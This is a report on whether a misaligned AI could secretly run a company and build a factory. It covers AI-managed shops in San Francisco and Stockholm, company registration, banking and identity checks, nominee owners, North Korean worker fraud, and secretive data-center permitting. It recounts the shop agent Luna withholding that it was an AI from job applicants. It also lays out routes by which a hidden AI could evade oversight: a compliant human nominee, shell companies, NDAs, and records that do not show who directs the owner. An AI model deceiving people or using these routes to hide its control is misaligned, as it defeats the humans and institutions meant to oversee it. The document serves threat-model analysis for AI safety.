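In April 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money, opened a gift shop in the city and put an agent called Luna in charge, according to SFist (2026). Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model. The startup gave it $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. Some got an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes.

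Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that telling them "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". An AI with no plan to take over can therefore have an ordinary commercial reason not to say who is in charge. But Luna's shop was a public experiment, and its staff soon knew whom they were working for, so it doesn't show how long an AI manager could pass for a human one.

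Luna was worse at managing people than at recruiting them. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff schedule and emailed everyone to ask whether somebody could come in. It once tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the storefront in San Francisco. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training but forgot the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs finally told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended firing the employee, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) was among the first reports of the dismissal, in August. The shop had not made a profit by then.

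Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and advertised for baristas. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for the tiny café, bought canned tomatoes that no dish used, and sometimes missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It often messaged them outside working hours. The café took in more than $5,700 in its first month or so, but less than $5,000 of its starting budget of over $21,000 was left, mostly because of one-time setup costs.

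The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labor authorities, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. That is an achievement for an AI manager, but the owners had announced that an AI ran the café, and the inspectors weren't trying to find out who was behind it.

Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said at a conference for executives that the company's agents do best when the operation is simple. When about 25 Fortune journalists tested another of its agents by sending it dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had never made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the deadline. The manager of a building site gets far more requests than that, and many of them depend on one another, since workers can't put up a wall until the foundation has set.

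These failures come from models that are already out of date, so nobody should rely on an AI staying this forgetful. A colleague of Petersson's blamed Mona's repeat orders on the limited amount of text the model could consider at once, which made it forget what it had already bought. When KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* covered the San Francisco shop on December 2, the screen on Luna's counter showed the name of a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

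The two businesses also had a human or company to handle legal matters for them, which a misaligned AI would lack. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease, helped with its permits and legally employed its workers, who get guaranteed pay whatever Luna decides. No legal system recognizes an AI as a person who can hire (Jurist, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026), so some human or company had to do these things.

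### From errands to a building site

An errand takes minutes or hours, far less than the years of work a factory takes. If clients had filled all 12,049 places on RentAHuman in February, and each job had lasted two hours, like the one in Budapest, the total would have been about 24,000 hours, or roughly 12 person-years. The workforce of 5,000 people employed for two years would supply 10,000 person-years, over 800 times as much.

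An AI could in principle divide a large project into very small jobs, but many more people would then see part of it. Two years of full-time work is equivalent to about 2,000 two-hour errands. If a different person did each errand, the overall risk of exposure would fall only if each of them were less than one two-thousandth as likely to expose the project as a full-time worker. That might be true of someone hired to walk in circles in Porto, but it's less likely to be true of someone who spends two hours inside a half-finished factory. Construction also can't be divided so finely, because anyone who came for only two hours would have to find the tools, learn where the last person stopped and avoid getting hurt.

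Construction workers have to return to the same site for months, so they learn what the building looks like, what gets delivered and who never visits. They eat lunch together and can compare what their supervisors have told them, which people working separately in Porto and Budapest could not do. Electricians, crane operators and engineers also know what similar buildings look like. An engineer who has built three warehouses will notice if the fourth has ten times the power supply it should need.

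Somebody on the site also has to be responsible for safety. American rules require a qualified person to inspect an open trench every day and to get workers out if it looks ready to collapse. European rules require a safety coordinator on any site with more than one contractor. An AI could write the plans and watch through cameras, but at least one knowledgeable person would still have to be on the site, with good reason to ask questions. If a worker dies, an American employer has eight hours to report it to the safety regulator, whose inspectors may then visit and ask more questions.

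None of this would necessarily reveal the director. The safety coordinator needs to know how deep the trench is and the electrician needs to know the voltage, but neither has to know who owns the company that owns the site. On ordinary projects, many such workers probably don't. It would be very hard to hide from a construction crew that they were building a robot factory, but the headquarters scenario doesn't require hiding that.

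The saboteurs and money mules are therefore a weaker precedent than they seem. Their clients could stay hidden because contact was brief and the recruits asked for little except money. People who work on one site for two years expect a contract, a payslip, insurance, and somebody to complain to when the pay is late, as the workers at Luna's shop had in Andon Labs.

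## Could an AI register, bank and pay staff as an employer?

The employer named on a payslip has to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Humans and companies qualify, but no legal system recognizes an AI as a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never took up the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against granting personhood to AI.

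The reasons are mostly practical. An employer owes its workers wages, and compensation if they are hurt on the job. If a company doesn't pay, a court can seize its property, and in serious cases its managers can go to prison. An AI has no property to seize, and nobody knows how to punish one. American law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, which is why Luna's staff legally worked for Andon Labs.

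To employ people, a misaligned AI would therefore need a company. Before its first payday, the company would have to deal with several authorities, a bank and an insurer, most of which ask for a human being.

### From registration to the first payday

In the United States, companies register with a state. Small businesses usually choose the limited liability company (LLC). To form one, someone files a short form, pays a fee and names an agent to accept legal papers. Many states don't ask who the owners are, and the filing office generally doesn't check who sent the form. The other main type of company, the corporation, needs directors. In Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of the Fortune 500, every director must be a human being.

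Britain requires every company to have at least one human director. Until recently it didn't verify anyone's identity, and its register listed directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Since November 2025, new directors and controlling shareholders have had to prove who they are, while many existing ones had up to a year to do so. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that the registry had sent 983,000 letters about missing proof by May, when about 5.5 million companies were registered. Most of the people concerned were probably late rather than fraudulent. The registry gained its full range of penalties in November 2026, but it can fine no more than £2,000. As of June, the government had set no date for checking limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies.

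An identity check is also a weaker safeguard when the director lives abroad. Tax Policy Associates' *UK companies with no UK director* (2025) counted 900,000 such companies and found them 17 times as likely to show signs of fraud as companies with a UK director. Directors in Britain risk fines and prosecution if they file false information, but in practice these penalties can't be enforced against directors abroad.

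Governments may also want to know a company's beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report this to the Treasury starting in 2024. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. On August 11, 2026, the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported.

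The new rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The rule requires reports only from certain foreign companies that register to do business in the United States, and they don't have to report American owners. The act itself is still law, and the law firm Butler Snow doubts that the matter is settled.

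Even the original requirement might have revealed little about a big factory. It exempted companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and over $5 million in annual sales, because shell companies seldom have any of these. A company would have had to report while building a robot factory but could have qualified for the exemption once it was selling robots.

The European Union adopted a package of stricter anti-money-laundering rules in 2024, most of which applies from July 2027. The package defines a beneficial owner as any human being who owns at least 25% of a company or controls it in some other way, and it gives national registers more power to check the information companies submit. A company that can't identify a beneficial owner has to name its senior managers instead. A new authority in Frankfurt began work in 2025 and will directly supervise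 some of the riskiest financial firms from 2028.

The company then needs a bank account. American banks must follow know-your-customer rules, which are separate from the reports that companies no longer have to make. Since 2018, a bank opening a company's first account has had to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can normally take the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt this.

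To pay wages, the company also needs an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The application must name a "responsible party", who has to be an individual with a taxpayer number and is supposed to be the person who controls the company. The company registers with its state for unemployment insurance, withholds tax from every paycheck and reports each new hire, usually within twenty days. If it keeps the withheld tax, the IRS can collect it from the personal assets of the people who should have paid it. British employers report to the tax authority on or before every payday.

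Nearly every American state requires employers to insure workers against injury, with Texas the main exception. The premium depends on the size of the payroll and the kind of work, and the insurer can audit both. The insurer doesn't have to find out who ultimately owns the company, but it has a financial reason to check whether people insured as office staff are operating cranes. British employers need at least £5 million of cover. German employers must join the accident insurer for their industry, whose inspectors can visit the workplace.

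Finally, the employer must check that each worker is allowed to work in the United States. Someone acting for the company examines the worker's documents within three business days of the start date and signs a form under penalty of perjury. The company can appoint almost anyone to do this. Employers in Britain and the EU must also check foreign workers' papers.

Workers have to prove their identity to an employer that doesn't have to tell them who owns it. For example, a new employee at a robot factory would show a passport and learn the company's name, but not necessarily its owner's.

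### Twenty-one imaginary consultants

Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested how well firms that set up companies for customers follow the identity rules of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. The rules require that investigators be able to trace any company to its real owner.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, in which researchers invented 21 consultants and wrote in their names to almost 3,800 firms in more than 170 countries. They made 7,146 approaches in 2010 and 2011. Each consultant asked for a company, said he wanted confidentiality, lower taxes and less legal liability, and asked what identity documents he would need. The researchers randomly varied his nationality and some details of his story, so that some customers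 looked much riskier than others.

The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, and partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches.

| Response to each approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
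| Asked for uncertified photo ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.7% | 10% |

*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that 22% of the replies in the first round came from firms willing to form a company without any identification. Including firms that accepted uncertified copies, 48% of the replies came from firms that failed to ask for proper identification.

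In the first round, a customer had to approach about 11 firms on average to get an offer that required no ID, and in the second, about 10. This difference may mean nothing, because the researchers had searched more thoroughly for firms the second time and the industry had changed, but there was no visible improvement after a decade of stricter rules.

A customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to get an anonymous company, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. American firms ignored most of the emails, probably because many don't serve foreigners. Of the 660 American replies, 274 offered a company without asking for identification.

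The firms reacted only to the most obvious danger signs. Outside the United States, they made an offer without requiring ID in response to 8.7% of approaches from low-risk customers and 8.9% of those from consultants who worked in government procurement in a corrupt country. The rate fell to 5.4% when the customer came from a country associated with terrorism and said he worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. In the United States, it fell from 11.1% to 5.8%.

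The 21 consultants were fictitious and dealt with the firms by email, so the experiment came close to testing whether an AI could obtain a company without using a real person's name. The results suggest that an AI could often get an offer after about a dozen attempts. But the researchers counted offers, not companies formed, and some firms might have asked for a passport later. The company would also need access to a bank to pay thousands of people.

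So the researchers tested banks as well. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how they set up 12 real shell companies, in places from California to the Seychelles, and sought accounts for them from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. About a third of the replies requesting documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers might have been enough.

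*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers. Banks were more likely to refuse or not reply when there were signs of terrorist financing. But a company's claimed annual revenue, whether $500,000 or $30 million, made little difference, which suggests that banks were following a routine rather than weighing profit against risk.

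Accounts were not necessarily easy to get, though. A bank that demands a passport from every customer applies the same check to an arms dealer as to a dentist. That check would stop an AI with no human helper, but the bank would have no particular reason to look closely at an AI that had found somebody with a valid passport and an ordinary-looking company.

### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has worked hard to defeat identity checks so that it can place programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and take most of their pay. The programmers have to get past some of the same identity, banking and tax checks that a misaligned AI would face as an employer, although the AI would be deceiving workers rather than an employer.

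The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes one of the largest cases. Christina Chapman used 68 stolen identities to help North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a major television network. She kept many of the employers' laptops at her home so that the work seemed to come from the United States. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities under the names of real Americans. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison.

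Another scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and deceived more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey created shell companies with no employees or operations, and the deceived employers paid millions of dollars into the shell companies' accounts. A judge sentenced the two men to 108 and 92 months in prison, respectively.

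Prosecutors have also brought many smaller cases. A Ukrainian who sold stolen identities received a 60-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. Two Americans who kept laptops at their homes got 18 months each, which the department counted as the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months. In October 2026 the department announced action against schemes that had affected more than 70 companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026).

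We can't calculate how often identity checks fail from these cases, because nobody knows how many North Koreans applied and were turned away. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* says the schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024, while CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* estimates $350 million to $800 million a year. If we guess that each job paid $100,000 a year, that range would equal 3,500 to 8,000 full-time jobs, which fits the FBI's description of "thousands" of such workers.

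Employers have had plenty of warning, including another joint alert from the United States and ten allies in July 2026 (CP24, 2026). The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) says that no single sign reliably identifies these workers, and that aggressive screening could harm many honest applicants and employees. Chapman's clients also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies but generally failed, so stricter checks may work better.

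Even the North Korean government, with thousands of trained people, has needed helpers inside the United States. According to the FBI, some helpers know what they are part of and others don't, and North Korean teams look for people with money problems who will do the work without asking questions. Like money mules, the helpers are easier to catch than the people they work for. When the two Wangs were sentenced in April 2026, eight other people charged in the case were still at large.

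### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law may already allow a company to operate without any humans. In his proposal, a person founds an LLC and signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company. The agreement commits the company to doing whatever a certain piece of software decides. The founder, who is the only member, then leaves.

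If the company survives this, it can still own property, hire people and go to court as a legal person, while the AI makes its decisions without being a legal person itself.

Bayern's argument depends on what happens to an LLC when its last member leaves. Under a model law that many states have adopted, the LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern treats this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because it isn't on the model law's list of rules that an agreement may not change.

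Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written widely on AI, rejected the idea in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). A court might well agree with him. The 90 days give a company time to find a new member, for instance after its only owner dies, and it would be odd to read them as permission never to have one. An operating agreement is also an agreement among members, so it is unclear whether it can still bind a company without any.

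Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He thought companies controlled by software were legally feasible and could be dangerous, and that governments competing for company registrations would be slow to prevent them. No court seems to have settled the question.

Even if Bayern is right, his company would have trouble becoming an employer. The IRS requires a company to name a human responsible party and to report within 60 days if that person changes. A bank has to identify an individual who runs the company. In Britain, the company would break the law by having no human director. It would also have needed a human founder.

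A misaligned AI would gain little from these legal workarounds. A human owner who stayed and followed its instructions would give it almost as much control, and no court would have to decide whether the company existed.

### What the human would have to know

An AI with no human helper would probably get stuck at the bank or the tax office, if not earlier, because it would need a human director, an identifiable person in charge of the account and a responsible party with a taxpayer number. It might get past these requirements with a stolen identity, as North Korea's workers often do. But the victim could discover the theft at any time, perhaps from a tax letter about a business they had never heard of, so a stolen identity would be a poor way to run a factory that has to operate for years.

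One willing adult with a valid passport and no criminal record could satisfy all of these requirements. The company would have a real director and a responsible party with a real taxpayer number, and the bank could verify the identity of the person in charge. The forms have no question about whether this person takes instructions from an AI, and many honest managers now take advice from one. Insurance and payroll records would still be evidence of the workforce's size and nature, but they would be traceable to the same person.

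Regulators already worry about nominees, people who hold a position in a company on someone else's behalf. Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* explains that a company can falsely report a nominee as its beneficial owner, and that the falsehood can be hard to prove. Nielson and Sharman's *Signatures for Sale* examines how criminals use nominees to hide who controls a shell company. British firms that supply nominee directors must assess the risk that a customer is laundering money, according to the government guidance *Director, Company Secretary and Nominee Shareholder Services*.

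But these rules are meant to identify a human behind the nominee. Suppose someone owns all the shares in a company, keeps the profits and does whatever an AI suggests. That person might well be the legal beneficial owner and could truthfully say so on every form. The register would be accurate but wouldn't show that the AI was really in charge.

A person can lend their name to a company while knowing very little about it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* describes a New Zealand shell company involved in an arms deal between North Korea and Iran. New Zealand law at the time required a company to name only one director, who could be a nominee. A court convicted Lu Zhang, who had lent her name to the company, of 74 counts of giving false addresses, but found that she had known of no other crimes. No one ever identified the people behind the deal.

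Zhang's company existed mostly on paper, though. The owner of a factory with 5,000 workers would have to sign leases and tax returns, deal with the bank and respond to the lawyer of anyone who got hurt. An AI could draft every letter, but the owner would be personally at risk if the payroll taxes went unpaid, and so would have good reason to ask where the money was coming from.

The owner still wouldn't have to know that the robots had back doors or that the AI was misaligned. They might think they were fronting for an investor who wanted to stay anonymous, and so not know who really ran the business or why. Or they might know that an AI ran it and see nothing wrong with that, much as Andon Labs does with Luna. The AI would then have to hide only its purpose and wouldn't need to invent a human boss, but the owner could tell the police who was in charge.

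In the model with knowers and observers, one such person adds very little to the chance of exposure, because the model treats all knowers alike. In reality, a suspicious banker or tax inspector would start with the person named on the forms, who would therefore face more questions than anyone on the assembly line.

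## What do permits and public records reveal about a hidden builder?

One willing person could meet most of the paperwork requirements for employing people, but a factory also needs land, electricity and water. The suppliers and the officials who approve the building learn something about the project. The best current evidence of how much they learn comes from the AI data centers that American technology companies are building. These sites can cover hundreds of acres, yet people nearby often go a year or more without knowing who wants to build one.

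### An offer for the farm

In March 2025, three men offered Timothy Grosser, a doctor in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for his 250-acre farm, NBC News reported (Kainz, 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*). One of them claimed to represent a "Fortune 100 company" but wouldn't identify it or himself. He asked Grosser to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal certain information. Grosser refused, though signing would have let him learn a little about the project's purpose, timeline and size. Eighteen of the twenty landowners who got offers signed contracts to sell if the project went ahead. Like a land option, which gives a developer the right to buy later at an agreed price, these contracts reserve land before the developer has to buy it.

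Developers often apply for permits through a shell company, give the project a code name and ask local officials to sign NDAs. Meta planned Minnesota's first large data center as "Project Bigfoot" through a company called Jimnist LLC. One of its representatives emailed the University of Minnesota under the name "Ken Confidential", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025). In July 2022, officials in the city of Rosemount signed an NDA that covered the company's name, the project's existence and the agreement itself, according to Public Record Media. The city then rezoned the land without publicly calling the project a data center. Meta revealed its involvement in 2023.

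NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them officials had signed NDAs and worked with apparent shell companies. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities with existing or proposed data centers. Bonds said the true number is probably higher, because some agreements may not count as public records. In Minnesota, eight of the 12 cities with known proposals had signed NDAs. Surveys like these miss proposals that are still completely secret.

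States don't always name the companies they subsidize, either. Route Fifty's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025) cites a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, which found that at least 36 states had subsidies specifically for data centers but only 11 disclosed which companies received them.

### Project Loon

Hermantown, a Minnesota city of about 10,000 people next to Duluth, kept a construction project's client and purpose secret from its residents. On May 31, 2024, the assistant city administrator signed an NDA with the construction company Mortenson, according to the A-Mark Foundation (2026). Mortenson was working for an unnamed client on what the city called "Project Loon".

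City officials knew the project's purpose by that September, when the city administrator emailed colleagues about a "data center next to MN Power substation". He said the mayor's response was "wow", according to Racket. In October, a manager at the developer confirmed by email that the project was a data center.

A fairly large group had signed NDAs, including 22 employees of St. Louis County, three of its commissioners and the regional sanitary district. The local utility, Minnesota Power, had an NDA with the client itself, according to Twin Cities PBS, so at least some of the utility's staff must have known the client's name.

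In May 2025, the city published the first part of an environmental review, which described 1.8 million square feet of "light industrial development" and didn't mention a data center. The final version estimated average electricity use at about 4 megawatts, based on a typical light industrial site. Large data centers commonly use 100 to 500 megawatts, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy and local residents filed against the city. The advocacy group had already guessed the project's purpose, and its comments on the first part of the review objected that the city had failed to describe the project as a data center.

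A letter that a consulting firm sent the city in January 2025 settled what the project was. It said that a construction company "intends to build a large data center complex". The Minnesota Star Tribune requested public records that spring, according to its *St. Louis County leaders blasted for signing data center-related NDAs*, and got the letter. The newspaper reported it on September 23, in *Northeastern Minnesota mystery project identified as data center* (2025), almost sixteen months after the city had signed the NDA.

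The client stayed hidden for five more months. In October 2025, the developer filed plans that gave the buildings' height and noise levels, but the public knew only that a Fortune 50 company was behind the project, according to the newspaper's *50-foot-tall buildings, noise levels among details revealed in new filings* (2025). The city council rezoned the land that month. MPR News' *Tech giant Google is behind controversial data center proposal in Hermantown* (2026) reported that Google identified itself as the company on March 3, 2026.

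Residents packed meetings, went to court and won some concessions. Google dropped a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks and cut the number of buildings from four to three. The council still approved the last major local agreements unanimously on October 30, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). Three lawsuits were still pending.

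### A supercomputer in 122 days

Elon Musk's company xAI moved much faster in Memphis, Tennessee. The property firm Phoenix Investors bought a former Electrolux factory there in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by March 2024, according to Ritter and Kirk (2025). The head of the city's chamber of commerce pitched Memphis to Musk in a video call on March 10, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*.

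The Greater Memphis Chamber announced the project on June 5 in *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024). It named xAI and described a giant supercomputer, but gave the location only as "a former manufacturing facility". When a reporter asked where this was, the head of the chamber said he couldn't identify it because of "global security concerns". The public therefore knew the project's purpose and who was behind it before being officially told the site, whereas in Hermantown people knew which land was involved long before they knew who wanted it.

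Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), a report from NPR, found that the mayor, the chamber of commerce and utility representatives knew about the project before it was announced. Officials at the local utility had signed NDAs. City council members learned of the project the night before the announcement or the same day. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who represents the district where the factory stands, heard about it on the evening news.

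Musk said the supercomputer started running over Labor Day weekend, 122 days after work began. If he meant work at the site, it began around the start of May, a month before the announcement.

To get enough electricity, xAI brought in gas turbines. Residents noticed them, and on August 1 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents some of the project's opponents, asked the county health department for any permits for them. The department had none. It told NPR that it regulated such turbines only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days.

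In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Its long-term plans became public after a newspaper obtained the application, according to Hardiman's *With xAI intending to keep turbines, community concerned about pollution*. That April, SELC hired a plane and photographed 35 turbines. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images later that month showed more than 30 in operation, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The company maintained that its turbines complied "with all applicable laws" (Fortune, 2025).

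An affiliate called MZX Tech bought a former power plant just across the Mississippi border that July. The public first learned in November that turbines were running there, when neighbors complained about the noise. By July 2026 the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, close to that of the state's largest power stations, according to Scientific American.

In Memphis, then, the permit files were a poor guide to which machines were at the site. Somebody had to see or hear the machines, ask to see a permit that didn't exist, and count the machines from the air. A robot factory would make less noise than a power station, so its neighbors might have less reason to ask about it.

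### Fifty thousand acres around an air base

Companies outside the AI industry also hide who is buying land. In 2018 a Delaware company called Flannery Associates began buying farmland in Solano County, California, between San Francisco and Sacramento. By mid-2023 it had spent more than $800 million on over 50,000 acres, more than one and a half times the area of San Francisco. Some of the land bordered Travis Air Force Base.

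County records showed which parcels Flannery owned, but Delaware didn't require the company to name its owners. Members of Congress worried that a foreign government was behind the purchases. The company's lawyer said Americans had provided 97% of the money and the rest came from British and Irish investors. According to the Wall Street Journal, an Air Force office that reviews foreign investment looked into the purchases for about eight months and couldn't identify the backers.

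In August 2023, the New York Times named the investors behind the company, including the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Jan Sramek, a former Goldman Sachs trader, ran the company, which wanted to build a new city. The reporters had seen a 2017 message in which Moritz described the idea to a potential investor, so the secret came out through people who knew it rather than through land records.

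Flannery hid its backers and purpose for about five years, even from federal investigators with a specific reason to look. But during that time it mostly owned farmland, which needs few new permits if nobody builds on it. County law required a public vote before anyone could turn the land into a city, so its owners could not have built much without explaining themselves. They proposed a measure for the November 2024 ballot and withdrew it that July.

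Government investigators were also looking for foreign money, so learning that the money was American would largely have settled their concern. A misaligned AI acting through an American owner could pass a review like this even if the investigators found the owner.

### A hidden client or a hidden purpose?

Officials who signed data center NDAs usually knew what the developer wanted to build. A city can't plan water pipes without knowing how much water a site needs, which depends on what the site is used for. Hermantown's officials knew the project was a data center a year before residents did, and the Memphis officials who negotiated with xAI knew which company it was and what it planned.

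In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the local development corporation signed an NDA with a shell company called Balloonist LLC in December 2023. According to Wisconsin Watch, the agreement mentioned only a "project", so the officials may not have known its purpose at first. By November 2024 the city council had approved a tax agreement that referred to a data center, although the agenda and minutes didn't. The public heard about the data center in February 2025. A news report linked it to Meta in April, and Meta confirmed this in December. The city of Menomonie had also signed an NDA with Balloonist, so anyone who saw both NDAs could connect the two projects.

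Officials who haven't signed an NDA can know much less than those who have. In Pima County, Arizona, county officials had signed one for Amazon's "Project Blue". Tucson's leaders, whose utilities would have supplied the project's water and power, said they were kept uninformed until late in the process. A leaked memo identified Amazon as the company involved, and Tucson's city council rejected the project after a public outcry.

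Data centers are therefore a good precedent for hiding a building's client. They are a weaker precedent for hiding its purpose, because they don't show that a city would approve a large building without learning what it was for. This limitation matters less for the headquarters scenario, which doesn't depend on hiding that a factory makes robots.

Identifying a hidden client also may not reveal who directs it. Hermantown residents didn't know which corporation they were dealing with, but they correctly assumed it was a large one run by humans. Once Google announced itself, there was little left to find out about who was in charge. If a robot company with an ordinary-looking owner had announced itself instead, people might have stopped asking who was in charge while the real director was still hidden.

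Some communities won't accept an unnamed client. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion data center without knowing whose it was, according to the AI Now Institute. In St. Charles, Missouri, the mayor spent months asking developers to let him share details of "Project Cumulus". They refused, thousands of residents campaigned against the project, and the developers withdrew it without naming the company behind them.

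### The records a factory creates

Different authorities learn about a large site at each stage of its development. The details vary by state, but the usual American records show roughly the following.

| Stage | Site | Purpose | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Exact boundaries | Usually nothing | Name of the buying company |
| Zoning and environmental review | Layout, size and height of buildings | General category, such as light industry | Applicant, who may be a builder or shell company |
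| Power and water connections | Location of lines and pipes | Strong clues from the amount requested | Customer, whose name may be confidential |
| Air permit | Position of generators, furnaces or paint lines | Equipment and expected pollution | Applicant and the company official who signs |
| Building permits and inspections | Structure, wiring and exits | Declared use | Owner on paper and contractors |
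| Workplace safety | Conditions during a visit | Machines and tasks that inspectors see | Employer |
| Payroll | Sometimes the workplace address | Number of workers and type of industry | Employer and its named responsible person |

Utility records are often the best evidence of what a building is for. In Mason County, Kentucky, officials turned down requests for documents because state law protects businesses still choosing a location. But Kainz found that the regional power cooperative's records listed a new customer planning a "2.2 gigawatt data center load". Few other buildings need nearly that much electricity. A robot factory would use far less, so its power request would look more like an ordinary car plant's.

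Like the bank and tax forms, permits and public records don't show who instructs the owner, and the name on them may belong to a front company. Quartz (2026) reports that a firm called Willowbend Capital applied for permits on Google's behalf while Google's name stayed out of public filings. Reporters can sometimes learn more by combining records with sources. Wayt, in *Elon Musk’s xAI Buys Building for Third Supersized Data Center*, identified the buyer from property records and a person who knew about the project.

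Building inspectors visit often during construction. American codes generally require them to check foundations before workers pour the concrete and wiring before walls cover it, and to approve the finished building before anyone moves in. They would get to know the site well over a two-year project, but they look for problems like bad wiring and blocked exits, and they may have little reason to return once the building opens.

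Other inspectors come much less often. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has counted about 1,850 inspectors, including those of its state partners, for 130 million workers at more than 8 million workplaces. That is about one inspector per 70,000 workers, so if inspectors divided their time evenly, a workforce of 5,000 would get about a fourteenth of one inspector's time. The union federation AFL-CIO has estimated that federal inspectors would need more than 180 years to visit every workplace they cover once. But inspectors give more attention to construction sites, serious accidents and complaints, so a large building site could expect a visit much sooner than the average office.

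Environmental inspectors visit large polluters more regularly. The Environmental Protection Agency recommends that states fully evaluate most major sources of air pollution every two years. But a factory that assembles robots and buys its electricity from the grid might not be a major source.

Many records also go unread until somebody objects to the project. The people who investigated Hermantown were worried about noise, water and the value of their homes. Such ordinary concerns help detection, because any large site can raise them and nobody has to suspect a hidden AI to start requesting documents. But the objections may come too late. The Texas Tribune reports that Crusoe, which is building a huge data center in Abilene, told grid officials that local outreach typically begins after a developer has secured the land and started choosing contractors and arranging finance.

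### The case for NDAs, and against them

Developers have ordinary reasons for secrecy. They don't want competitors to learn where they plan to build, and plans may change several times before anyone applies for a permit. Landowners may also raise their prices when they learn that a rich company needs their land. Flannery sued a group of landowners for $510 million in 2023, accusing them of conspiring to raise prices.

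In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, Wes Cummins, who runs the data center company Applied Digital, said that NDAs help keep officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules, because his company's shares trade publicly and news of a large project could move their price. He admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people". Louisiana's economic development secretary argued that NDAs let companies tell officials more than they otherwise would.

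But companies do build without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana didn't use them for a $10 billion data center and posted the project's agreements on its website. Chaska, Minnesota, declined to sign one with the developer CloudHQ, but the company kept negotiating and later won preliminary approval.

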